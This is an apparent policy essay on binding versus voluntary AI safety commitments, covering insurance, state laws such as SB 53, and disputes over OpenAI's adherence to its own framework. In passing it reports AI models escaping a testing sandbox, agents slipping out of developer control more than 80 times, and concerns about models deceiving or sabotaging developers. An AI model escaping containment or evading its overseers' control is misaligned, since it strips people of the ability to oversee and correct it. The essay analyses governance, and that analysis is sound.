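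Insurers might have a stronger motive to check. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners lose at most $100 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the larger loss. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage can charge careless developers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. A developer would then pay more for being careless every year, instead of only after a disaster.

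Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers' efforts to prevent losses could outweigh this effect for catastrophic AI accidents, but probably not in an ordinary insurance market, where insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. Trout wants governments to require cover for catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own together. He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research. His proposal is most convincing for disasters that an insurer could survive, because insurers have no financial reason to worry about a disaster, such as human extinction, that they wouldn't survive to pay for.

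### How far the law turns promises into duties

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) gave some voluntary promises legal force from January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow their published frameworks and not mislead the public about doing so. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

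| Measure | When it applies | What developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The state registers developers and can fine them |
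| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | First deadline 31 December 2026 | Form a safety team, hire an auditor and set internal controls | Each company's own auditor and board |

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could matter more than the fines if auditors examine what companies do as well as what they write, but they won't begin for another year.

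The Accord has no legal force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor, so the promise is easier to check than the vaguer ones of 2023.

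SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law stops a developer from secretly ignoring its policy, but not from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

The fines are also small. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A $1 million fine can't outweigh the loss from a long pause, although a finding that a company broke the law might frighten customers and investors.

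Legal force can make companies promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where it could be ambitious without risking a fine. An outsider predicting Anthropic's conduct therefore has to choose between a detailed statement of its intentions and a thinner document that a court might enforce.

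### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own written rules. The February 2026 allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for such a model, to protect against it deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

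OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

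The dispute shows how much a developer can gain from vague wording. If nobody can rule on its meaning before a release, the company's own reading governs the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. Developers would probably write more carefully if they expected judges to read safety frameworks the same way.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no risk tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6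 Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just highlighted. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new model to publish summaries of the risk assessments their frameworks call for, so private tiers might not be enough.

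Neither allegation appears to have led to a public enforcement action under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating. The office did open a formal investigation over the Hugging Face attack and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

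California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

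California is asking for an order that would make OpenAI stop the risky testing, which could hurt the company far more than a $1 million fine. The state is also using OpenAI's earlier assurances as evidence that the company misled people. If the state wins, breaking a public promise about safety will have more serious consequences, and developers may respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them.

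### The case against binding early

People who write rules in advance have to guess what the danger will look like. In 2025, California's legislators restricted some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report the 2026 Hugging Face attack because it killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage. The law also excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running when its models escaped.

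Binding rules can also put pressure on the people who measure danger, as Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. After the dispute about its coding model, xAI released another model that scored 49% on the test with the 50% limit. This could be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if xAI had aimed just below the limit.

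Strict rules can also provoke a backlash. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that was more demanding than SB 53, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it. Karnofsky worries that expensive rules with modest benefits will turn people against safety policies in general. The policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards.

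Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. That is a fair reply to Ball, and it partly answers the problem of outdated rules, since an expert body could revise them faster than a legislature. It is a weaker answer to the worry about measurement. Unless outsiders run the test, a developer that would lose billions by reporting a dangerous result has a reason to hope for a different one, no matter who writes the rule.

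### When to bind and when to stay flexible

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed this trade-off in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) for people who are tempted to spend too much now, but who may also have good reasons to spend that nobody else can verify. A strict savings plan would prevent overspending, but it would also stop them from paying for an emergency. The economists found that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule is to require people to save a minimum amount and let them choose freely beyond that. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

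The same reasoning could apply to how much AI labour a developer gives to safety research. Suppose the right share is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and only the developer can tell which. Competitive pressure makes it choose too low a share. The table shows the average gap between its choice and the right share under three rules.

| Rule | Pressure lowers its choice by 10 points | Pressure lowers its choice by 20 points |
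|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses freely | 10 points | 18 points |
| The share must be exactly 30% | 12 points | 12 points |
| The share must be at least 20% | 8 points | 12 points |

Under mild pressure, free choice is better than a fixed share, and a minimum is better than both. Under strong pressure, free choice is the worst, and the minimum does no better than the fixed share because the developer rarely chooses to exceed it. In this example, too much safety research is as bad as too little. If too little could lead to a catastrophe, the minimum should be higher.

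Commitment is therefore most useful when temptation is strong and people already know roughly what the right action is. One example is a rule that an experimental hacking model must have no route to the internet. Developers know why the rule matters, they are unlikely to stop needing it, and staff in a hurry will be tempted to take shortcuts. Flexibility is better for choosing alignment methods, because opinions about them can reverse within two or three years and a developer gains little by using one that doesn't work.

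Auditors can help developers make promises that are both stricter and more flexible. Amador and colleagues assume that outsiders can't verify the reasons for an exception, so the rule can't depend on those reasons. If an auditor could confirm that a model was less dangerous than expected, the rule could safely allow the developer to relax its safeguards.

A pause when AI can automate AI research is the hardest case, because developers will be strongly tempted to continue and very uncertain about the right action. A fixed rule written now might require a pause of the wrong length or rely on the wrong test, while a developer left to choose freely would probably favour itself. It may be easier to settle in advance who will decide. A developer could give an outside body the power to stop its largest training runs, and the access needed to judge them, without specifying now exactly what should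 trigger a stop. The developer would have to hand over that power while it still considers a halt unlikely, because its leaders will be least willing to do so when they expect the outside body to use it.
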